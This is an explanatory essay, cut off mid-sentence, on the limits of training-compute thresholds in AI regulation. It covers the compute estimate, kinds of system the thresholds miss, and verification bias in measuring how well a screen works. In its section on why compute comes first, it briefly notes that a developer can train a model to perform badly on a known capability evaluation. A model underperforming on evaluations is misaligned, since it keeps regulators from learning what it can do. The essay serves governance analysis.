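# AI systems that training-compute thresholds cannot flag

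## What a training-compute screen counts and which systems it leaves out

A training-compute threshold is a rule that selects AI models for closer scrutiny according to how much arithmetic was used to train them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such rules, and a US executive order contained one until President Trump revoked the order. The rationale is that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or goes wrong. Computation is also easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

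Such a rule is a *compute screen*, and the number at which it selects a model is its *compute line*. The main laws set that line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute lines but call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, want regulators to use it only as a first filter, and acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. Whether a better count would catch those models depends on where their capability comes from, so this section starts with what the count includes.

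### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take about a year to perform 10^26. Real training runs would need more chips, because chips fall short of their rated speed in practice.

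A language model passes through three stages. In *pretraining*, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) a little at a time to reduce its errors. *Post-training* is any training after that, including fine-tuning on examples of a particular task and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the program adjusts it according to their scores. In *inference*, the finished model computes replies to users' prompts.

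For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4N, so each token requires about 6N operations in total. The estimate leaves out some work, such as the extra operations needed to relate distant parts of a long text to one another, and it excludes trial runs that the developer discarded.

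DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked case. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the 10^25 line and about 3% of the 10^26 line. The result depends heavily on counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only a small part of them for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European line.

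Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, because running a model doesn't adjust its parameters and so requires only the forward pass. A reply of 10,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly two ten-billionths of its pretraining compute. Since training takes 6N per token, total inference compute equals training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is about 44 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. For systems with very many users, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, cumulative inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

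Experts disagree about which of these operations count as "training compute", and there was no agreed standard for measuring it when either of these two works appeared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, because a modest error then equals a few months of growth. That is fair for modest errors, but confusing DeepSeek-V3's total parameters with its active parameters produces an eighteenfold error, equal to about two years of growth.

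The calculation above counts only pretraining compute, which is the simplest case. Several laws count more. The EU's total is cumulative, and the three state laws explicitly add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretraining count is still the right place to start because it shows most clearly what kinds of systems a threshold can miss.

### The lines in law

The EU AI Act sets two compute thresholds for different purposes. The higher is 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. The law presumes that a general-purpose AI model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can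 also classify a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision.

The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold, which the Commission summarises as more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language. The law firm Freshfields stresses that this is only an indication. A speech-transcription model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is still too narrow to qualify, and a broadly competent model trained with less may qualify.

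The first training-compute threshold in the United States came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order when he took office. States have since adopted the same threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois among them as having enacted laws on frontier AI.

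The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and including both types keeps developers from avoiding the law by switching number formats. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as rewritten by a later bill, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition in almost identical words. In the table below, New York's starting date comes from IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, and Illinois's signing date comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation.

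| Instrument | Compute line | Purpose of the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings evaluation, mitigation, incident-reporting and security duties | In force; line unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines under the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, with the ability to generate language | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Published 18 July 2025; indicative only |
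| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Required developers to notify the government and share red-teaming results | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Requires a public report on each new frontier model and reports of critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | Signed 29 September 2025; in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
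| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about thirty times the lowest of these thresholds and below all the others. On compute alone, the EU guidelines would indicate that it is a general-purpose model, the Act would not presume systemic risk, and the American statutes would not cover it.

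None of these thresholds is meant to be permanent. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The state's legislators also wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

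### Misses by construction

If a training-compute screen does not flag a model that later turns out to be dangerous, the miss could have any of several causes, and they call for different fixes.

A *miss by construction* occurs when a dangerous system goes unflagged because the quantity counted, however accurately measured, does not include what makes the system capable. One way to recognise it is to ask how much lower the count would have been if the developer had left out the step that made the model dangerous. In a miss by construction, the count would have been the same or nearly the same. For a conventional large language model, it would have been much lower, because the model's ability comes mostly from a very large pretraining run.

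A threshold set too high is a different problem. If a developer pretrains a dangerous conventional model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a law with a threshold of 10^26 will miss it. Training compute did track the danger in this case, so lowering the threshold would fix the law. A suitable threshold can also become too high as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms for large language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. This change affects conventional models roughly equally, so a regulator can lower the threshold to match.

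A low enough threshold would flag every model, but the drawbacks of lowering it depend on whether training compute tracks danger. If it does, a lower threshold adds the next most capable tier of models. Otherwise, the regulator catches a dangerous small model only by also flagging every harmless model of the same size, and still cannot tell them apart.

A screen can also miss a model because its developer misreports the compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^24. It may be lying, or it may have left out a stage that the law includes, which is easy to do when nobody has settled the method for counting. Checking the figure corrects this kind of miss. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of training compute is that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify how much a customer used without learning how the model works. Checking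 doesn't help with a miss by construction, because the declared figure was right.

Deliberate evasion is harder to separate from these blind spots, since a developer who wants to stay under a threshold may well use one of them to do it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists four such techniques, following Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Whether any of these is evasion depends on the developer's motive, and most have ordinary commercial uses. A company that trains a small model on a large one's answers may only want a product that is cheap to run. A rule against evasion would cover a developer who did this to avoid scrutiny but not one who did it to save money, though the two models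 might be equally capable.

All three state laws also apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that fails any of these conditions is excluded by definition, even if it was trained with 10^27 FLOP. One of the four kinds of system below is excluded this way as well as missed by construction.

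### Four kinds of system

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities in a shorter training run, but a count of the student's pretraining compute omits the teacher's training. By the formula, training a student with 30 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens of its teacher's answers takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is true whether the teacher was the strongest model in the world or a mediocre one, although the resulting students would differ a great deal. New York's original RAISE Act also covered any model that a developer derived from a frontier model through distillation. The law firm Cooley reports in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended version dropped that clause, along with a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million.

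A second source of capability is computation at the moment of use, called inference. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Software can also run the model in a loop with tools and a memory, so that it works on a task for hours. Because this happens after training, the training count is the same for a user who asks for one quick reply and for one who pays for ten thousand attempts. To show the possible size of the effect, Ansari describes a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also finds that neither the EU Act nor the revoked executive order addresses inference, and the three state laws list only training and modification by the developer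 among the operations they count.

A training-compute screen can miss the effect of reinforcement learning, which can improve a model using little compute. The model tries a task, a checking program or a human rater scores the attempt, and the training program makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The gain depends heavily on the quality of the tasks and the scoring, neither of which is measured in FLOP. A count of pretraining compute leaves this stage out. California's law includes it, but a small stage adds little to the total. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in one of the largest cases they knew of. They also report estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, purely as arithmetic, a 14% addition would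 bring the count to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the European threshold, while the model's capability could match that of one trained with between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates date from 2023 and cover more than reinforcement learning, so they illustrate how much capability can grow with little change in the compute count, but they are weak evidence about any particular current model.

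Unlike the other three, biological design tools need not depend on a larger model or a later stage. They are models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences or genomes, to predict or design biological objects. Their capability comes from the content of that data and from their narrow aim, but the formula counts only the number of tokens, so a trillion tokens of genetic sequence and a trillion tokens of newspaper text give the same C for a model of the same size. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is the same figure only by coincidence. The biological threshold lapsed with the order, and the state laws did not replace it. Because those laws cover only foundation models, a tool that only designs proteins would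 stay outside them even if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

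## Why a screen's measured accuracy depends on which models were tested

A regulator that runs a compute screen will want to know how many dangerous models get past it. The standard measure is *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous models that the screen flags. Measuring sensitivity requires a *reference test*, a fuller examination that establishes which models are dangerous. For AI models, the reference test is a capability evaluation, in which testers try to get the model to do something harmful or a safe stand-in for it.

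A screen's measured accuracy depends as much on which models the testers examined as on the screen itself. Doctors have the same problem with cheap tests for disease, and medical statisticians have studied it for more than forty years under the names spectrum bias and verification bias. This section applies these ideas to compute screens by analogy, since no established literature applies either one to compute thresholds, and the worked AI examples below are hypothetical.

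### Spectrum bias

The idea goes back to a 1978 article by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although they didn't use the term. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), they observed that clinical studies with too narrow a range of people with or without the disease can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

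One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours release. Gold and Goldenberg, in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*, recall that the first results came from patients with established colon cancer and caused enough excitement that word spread of a definitive test for the disease. Wider studies then showed that the test missed cancers, particularly early ones, and was positive in some people with other cancers or no cancer. *Early Assessment of Colorectal Cancer by Quantifying Circulating Tumor Cells* reports that, among 90 patients, CEA had a sensitivity of 29% at stages I and II, 50% at stage III and 60% at stage IV. At these rates, a study that recruited only stage IV patients would report about twice the sensitivity of one that recruited only early cases, which are the cases screening is most meant to find.

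Part of the effect comes from borderline cases. Suppose a disease is defined as having blood sugar above some cut-off. Every measurement contains some error, so people whose true value is close to the cut-off get wrong results most often, and the test looks worse in a group with many such people. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity is 97% in a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population. A family doctor who relied on the hospital figures would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance was 50%.

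A test of a compute threshold could easily repeat the hospital study's mistake. If the test used a dozen famous frontier models as the dangerous cases and a few hundred hobbyists' models as the harmless ones, nearly all the famous models would be above 10^25 FLOP and all the hobbyists' models below it. The threshold would look close to perfect, but the test would have left out every model that anyone was unsure about.

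A test may also detect only some kinds of a disease. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives a hypothetical example in which about 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor. Even a flawless test for the antibody could not identify the other 20%, which is close to what happens with a miss by construction.

When a screen works differently on different kinds of model, its overall sensitivity is a weighted sum:

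overall sensitivity = sum over all kinds of (share of dangerous models that are of that kind) × (sensitivity for that kind)

Suppose a compute line flags 95% of dangerous large pretrained models and none of the dangerous models of other kinds, such as distilled models or biological design tools. If large pretrained models make up 90% of all dangerous models, overall sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.855

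If they make up half, it is

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.475

The threshold is the same in both cases and the operations are counted correctly, but the share of dangerous models the screen catches falls from 0.855 to 0.475. A regulator who measured the first figure could, a few years later, be relying on a screen that achieves only the second, without any sign of a fault.

Better measurement can raise the total only slightly. With the dangerous models split evenly, raising the sensitivity for large pretrained models from 0.95 to 1.00 lifts the total from 0.475 to 0.50. Zero is too low for the other kinds, since some distilled models use enough training compute of their own to cross the line. If the screen caught a fifth of the models of these other kinds, the total would be 0.575. A single overall percentage doesn't show these differences between kinds of model. Usher-Smith and colleagues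 want medical researchers to report enough about their patients for readers to judge how far accuracy varies between groups. The equivalent for a compute screen would be a separate sensitivity for each kind of model, which readers could use to recalculate the total as the mix changed.

### Verification bias

In the cases so far, the testers knew which models were dangerous. Usually they know this only for the models they chose to examine, and a screen influences that choice. Begg and Greenes analysed this problem for medical tests in *Biometrics* in 1983. Researchers commonly estimated a test's accuracy from only the patients who went on to get a definitive diagnosis, which can seriously bias the result.

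Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use prostate cancer as their typical example of verification bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the reference test, to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood exceeds a set value, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Men below that level seldom have a biopsy, so little is known about how many of them have cancer. The same problem arises with heart disease, because doctors generally X-ray the coronary arteries after an abnormal exercise test but not after a normal one. Reviewers cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. In the heart-scan data that *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) uses for teaching, only 471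 of 2,688 patients had the arterial X-ray.

Now take 1,000 AI models, of which a compute screen flags 40. Evaluators test those 40 and find that 20 are dangerous. Sensitivity is

dangerous flagged models ÷ (dangerous flagged models + dangerous unflagged models)

A miss can be recorded only if someone tests an unflagged model. If nobody does, the recorded number of misses is zero and the sensitivity comes out as 20 ÷ 20, or 100%, however good or bad the screen is. A regulator who flagged 40 models at random and tested only those would also get 100%, as long as at least one turned out to be dangerous.

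The false alarms, meanwhile, are easy to see, because twenty developers had a harmless model evaluated and can say so. An agency that reviews its threshold every year, as California's Department of Technology must, would then have evidence that the threshold is too low but none that it is too high or in the wrong place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds centre on what regulators can measure, even where regulators cannot fully measure the risk, and the test results that a threshold generates will be skewed in the same way. European law adds to this skew by tying the duty to evaluate mainly to the threshold. Evaluators have tested some models below the thresholds, but those models were not a random sample.

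Testing more flagged models wouldn't help either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator could learn a great deal about false alarms by testing all 165, but would still learn nothing about the models the threshold misses.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

The remedy is to test some unflagged models and scale up the result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg–Greenes method as using the proportions of diseased and healthy people among those who had the reference test to estimate the numbers among those who did not. For a screen that either flags a model or doesn't, the formula is

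corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ is the number of flagged models, p₁ is the share of tested flagged models that are dangerous, and n₀ and p₀ are the corresponding figures for unflagged models.

Return to the 40 flagged models, all tested, with 20 dangerous. From the 960 unflagged models, the regulator draws 96 at random, and evaluators find 2 dangerous ones. The estimates are:

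- dangerous flagged models: 40 × 20/40 = 20
- dangerous unflagged models: 960 × 2/96 = 20
- corrected sensitivity: 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%

The evaluators tested every flagged model but only one in ten unflagged models, chosen at random, so each dangerous model in the random sample represents about ten. Pooling the 136 tested models without adjusting for this would have given an incorrect figure of 20 ÷ 22, or 91%.

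A correction of this size isn't unusual. *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026) applied the correction to a molecular test on 404 thyroid lumps that might be cancerous. Surgery settled the diagnosis for 111 of the 112 lumps with a positive result, but for only 55 of the 292 with a negative one. After correction, sensitivity fell from 81% to 45% (95% confidence interval 30% to 69%), while specificity, the share of harmless lumps that the test correctly cleared, rose from 38% to 76%. The uncorrected figures had made the test look better at finding cancer than at clearing harmless lumps, and the correction reversed that ranking.

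The width of that interval points to the method's main practical weakness. Everything depends on how many missed cases turn up in the sample, and the number is often tiny. In the AI example, one model more or less changes the answer a lot:

| Dangerous models among the 96 tested | Estimated number missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 40% |
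| 4 | 40 | 33% |

Finding 2 dangerous models in a sample of 96 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.25% to 7.3% for the rate of dangerous models. Across 960 models, that range corresponds to between about 2 and 70 missed models, and a sensitivity from roughly 89% down to 22%. The best single estimate of sensitivity is about 50%, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it heavily.

The top row of the table is the most misleading, because a sample with no dangerous models seems to restore the perfect score. If a share p of the unflagged models is dangerous, the probability that 96 random draws include none of them is (1 − p)^96. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/96, or 3.1%, an approximation called the rule of three. So even if the sample contains no dangerous models, the 95% upper limit is about 3.1% of the 960 unflagged models, or about 30 missed. Sensitivity could then be as low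 as 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. By the same rule, the regulator would need to test about 290 unflagged models and find none dangerous to lower the limit to 10 missed models.

Medical researchers have made this mistake. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also examine a larger study of heart scans, which verified 1,853 of 14,273 patients and found 32 missed cases. They calculate that finding 25 would have moved the corrected sensitivity only from 65% to 68%. The correction becomes stable when the sample contains dozens of missed cases. A regulator may struggle to find that many, because a good screen misses few and a full capability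 evaluation takes far more work than reading a training log.

### What the correction assumes

The formula treats the tested unflagged models as typical of all the unflagged models. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether a case gets the reference test may depend on the screen's result but not on anything else connected with the danger. Choosing at random which unflagged models to test satisfies the assumption by design. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) similarly uses probability sampling to choose which patients' records researchers check by hand.

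Without a random draw, the estimate can be too high or too low. The patients who had surgery despite a negative thyroid test probably had some other worrying sign, in which case cancer was more common among them than among those who did not have surgery, and the corrected 45% is too low. Evaluators who pick small AI models because of alarming rumours would overestimate the number of misses in the same way. Evaluators who depend on volunteers might underestimate it, since a developer with something to hide is less likely to volunteer. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that once doctors refer patients for reasons beyond the test result, even the test's predictive values (the share of positive or negative results that are right) become unreliable. Statisticians can adjust for those reasons only if somebody recorded them.

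A harder problem arises when a whole kind of system cannot enter the sample. Suppose the regulator compiled its list of 960 unflagged models from companies that sell general-purpose models. Fifty biological design tools are not on the list, and 10 of them are dangerous. The true sensitivity is 20 ÷ (20 + 20 + 10), or 40%. The estimate would still be 50% even if evaluators tested all 960 listed models, because the formula leaves out the design tools. The confidence interval does not account for this error either, because it reflects only random variation in which listed models are sampled. This matters for compute screens because the kinds of system that a training count misses are also likely to be missing from a list of AI models. For example, a person who downloads a model and trains it further at home may never tell anyone.

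A random sample can miss a rare kind of model even when it is drawn from a complete list. If 10 of the 960 models are of one rare kind, a random tenth of the list will contain none of them about 35% of the time. The usual solution is to sort the list by kind and sample each kind separately. Suppose the 960 are 900 ordinary small models and 60 distilled ones. Evaluators test 60 of the ordinary models and find 1 dangerous, which implies 15 in all. They test 36 of the distilled models and find 4 dangerous, which implies about 7 in all. The total is similar to before, but the regulator now also knows that the distilled models are several times as likely to be dangerous, and has the separate figures needed for the weighted sum. This method requires knowing which models are distilled, and a finished model doesn't come with a reliable record of its teacher.

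For models that compute heavily at inference, a regulator must also decide what to sample. A random sample of models may be complete and still leave out the dangerous ways of running them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI. To find the cases a training-compute threshold misses this way, a regulator would have to sample combinations of a model, its tools and its computing budget, and nobody has a list of those.

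### When the reference test is wrong

All the arithmetic above assumes that capability evaluations are correct. Medical reference tests are imperfect too, and Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list "imperfect gold standard bias" among five main types of error. An AI evaluation can go wrong in more ways than a biopsy can. Testers may write poor prompts, leave out a tool that a real attacker would use, or stop after ten attempts when the model would have succeeded on the hundredth. They also measure only capability, while harm also depends on who can get hold of the model and what else they would need.

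Testing flagged models more thoroughly than unflagged ones can inflate a screen's measured sensitivity. Suppose 20 flagged and 20 unflagged models are dangerous, so the true sensitivity is 50%. If the evaluation detects 80% of each group, the regulator counts 16 and 16 and still arrives at 50%, though it underestimates how many models are dangerous. But if evaluators spend weeks on each flagged model and find all 20, then give the unflagged sample a quick automated test that detects only half of the dangerous ones, the estimated number of misses drops from 20 to 10 and the measured sensitivity rises to 67%. Cases like this fall under Kohn and colleagues' category of differential verification bias, in which the reference test differs between positives and negatives. A regulator could easily make this mistake, since the reason for having a screen is to spend more effort on flagged models.

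False alarms in the evaluation itself push the estimate the other way. Of the 960 unflagged models, 940 are harmless, so wrongly failing even 1% of harmless models would, after scaling up, add about 9 false misses to the 20 real ones and lower the estimated sensitivity to 41%. With only two dangerous models in the sample, a regulator would do well to have a second team examine both before multiplying the count by ten.

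## First view: keep training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold can miss some dangerous models and still be the best way to decide which models to examine first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes the same position. Both would require a developer whose model exceeds the threshold to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Neither work treats training compute alone as proof that a model is dangerous or safe.

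### Why compute comes first

Much of the case for this view is that training compute can be measured before training starts. If a regulator wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training, both need to know beforehand that the model matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the point when a quantity can be measured its "determination time". This comes before training for compute, after development for capabilities, and only after deployment for impact. A rule based on test results or user numbers therefore comes too late to govern the training run.

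Compute is also expensive. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff and experiments. A threshold in that range excludes universities, hobbyists and most start-ups without needing an exemption for them, and the developers above it can afford an evaluation. A lower threshold would cover far more developers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time the article appeared.

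Unless its training methods improve, a developer would find it hard to evade a compute threshold without making its model perform worse. Outsiders can also check how much compute was used, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Capability evaluations are easier to manipulate, since a developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on a known one. Even an honest evaluator struggles to prove that a model lacks a capability. In a rough ranking of possible measures, Heim and Koessler rate training compute "medium" for correlation with risk and "high" for ease of measurement, ease of outside checking and resistance to evasion. They rate evaluations "medium to high" for correlation with risk, but "low to medium" for resistance to evasion.

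That "medium" reflects how loosely compute is linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to improve its capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the more burdensome a duty is, the better the measure that triggers it should be. Notification and testing cost relatively little, so a crude measure can justify them. Expensive safeguards should mostly require better evidence. Some precautions, such as strong security, can start at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if tests show the model doesn't need them.

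More recent supporters qualify their support more heavily. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute perhaps most useful as an initial measure, and warns that better data and new model designs can raise capability without more compute. In September 2026 Ansari called compute thresholds necessary but insufficient, and accepted them as a pre-screen at the training stage only. Ansari also rejected the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. Compute can still be a useful filter without determining capability, but the weaker the link between the two, the more a regulator needs some other reason to expect danger to appear first in systems above the threshold.

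### Why new dangers should appear first in large models

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply such a reason. They start from the falling cost of training. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Their model describes what a developer gets for its money:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

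Here, i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance requires less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

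Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, all of whom want capability X. At first nobody can afford to train a model that has it. After one round of improvements the large developer can, after a second the mid-sized company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large developer has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot reach. X therefore appears first in a model trained with a great deal of compute, so if it is dangerous, society has some time to prepare before it spreads. They call this interval the critical period.

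Two estimates from the literature give a rough idea of its length. Suppose, as before, that algorithmic progress halves the operations needed for a capability every nine months, and that the operations a dollar buys double every 2.1 years. The money needed then halves about 1.8 times a year. For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget, the delay is

log₂(100) ÷ (1/0.75 + 1/2.1) ≈ 6.64 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 3.7 years

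If the leader first reached the capability with 10^26 FLOP, the follower would by then need about 3.4 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. The filter would miss the follower's model, but the regulator could have known about the danger for more than three years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the capability after only about 1.8 years, using about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

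This calculation shares three simplifications with the three-actor example: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from improvements, and everyone uses only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each one. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, which lengthens their lead. But others can also use a leader's model through a paid service, download its parameters if the developer publishes them, or steal them. If the developer publishes the model, everyone gains access to its capabilities at once, which ends the critical period.

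### When the warning fails

The regulator gets a warning only if the most capable models are above the threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds set above, at and below the current frontier. In July 2024 they put the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP above it, because no developer had officially reported a model that large. Some more recent frontier models are reportedly still under that threshold. If a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 flags no one, and the regulator misses the critical period. The diffusion argument therefore supports the European threshold better than the American ones.

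Somebody must also notice the danger and act on it. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what its model can do only after malicious users have access to it. They want governments to require evaluations, arrange for developers to share the results, and use the time to build defences. The leaders' stronger models could help, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. In biology a lead may help much less, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

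The argument also assumes that the models the screen misses follow models that it flags. Distilled models fit this assumption best, because a student cannot exist before its teacher. The screen still gives no warning if the teacher was itself below the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 would be under every law that presumes or regulates high risk. Any warning may also be very short, because a student's developer doesn't have to wait for training to become cheaper, so the 3.7 years above do not apply.

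Models improved by reinforcement learning that takes little compute also usually reach a capability after large developers' models do, as long as large developers use the same methods. Heim and Koessler doubt that post-training will let a model skip several generations of pretraining, and note that some techniques work better on larger models. A small developer could still reach a capability first in a specialised field if it had good tasks and a reliable way to score them while large developers were working on something else.

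With heavy inference, who reaches a new capability first depends on who uses the compute. Large developers have better models and more chips, so they can usually get there first if they try. But a user who devotes a lot of compute to one task may find something that the developer's evaluators missed because they stopped earlier. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes heavy inference as a big challenge for compute thresholds, but reports that the main limit at the time was that many techniques plateaued, so someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might have been unable to use most of it well. These plateaus support using training compute as a first filter only while they last, and researchers are trying to get past them.

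Biological design tools do not fit the argument, as Pilz and colleagues concede in a footnote. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon, and they may also need little compute. A larger, flagged model does not have to come before these tools. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. They may be right, but that pattern would give no warning about the exceptions.

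### What later review cannot reach

The main objection to a first filter is that a careful second stage cannot help with a model that never gets there. If a dangerous model must pass through both stages before a regulator acts, then

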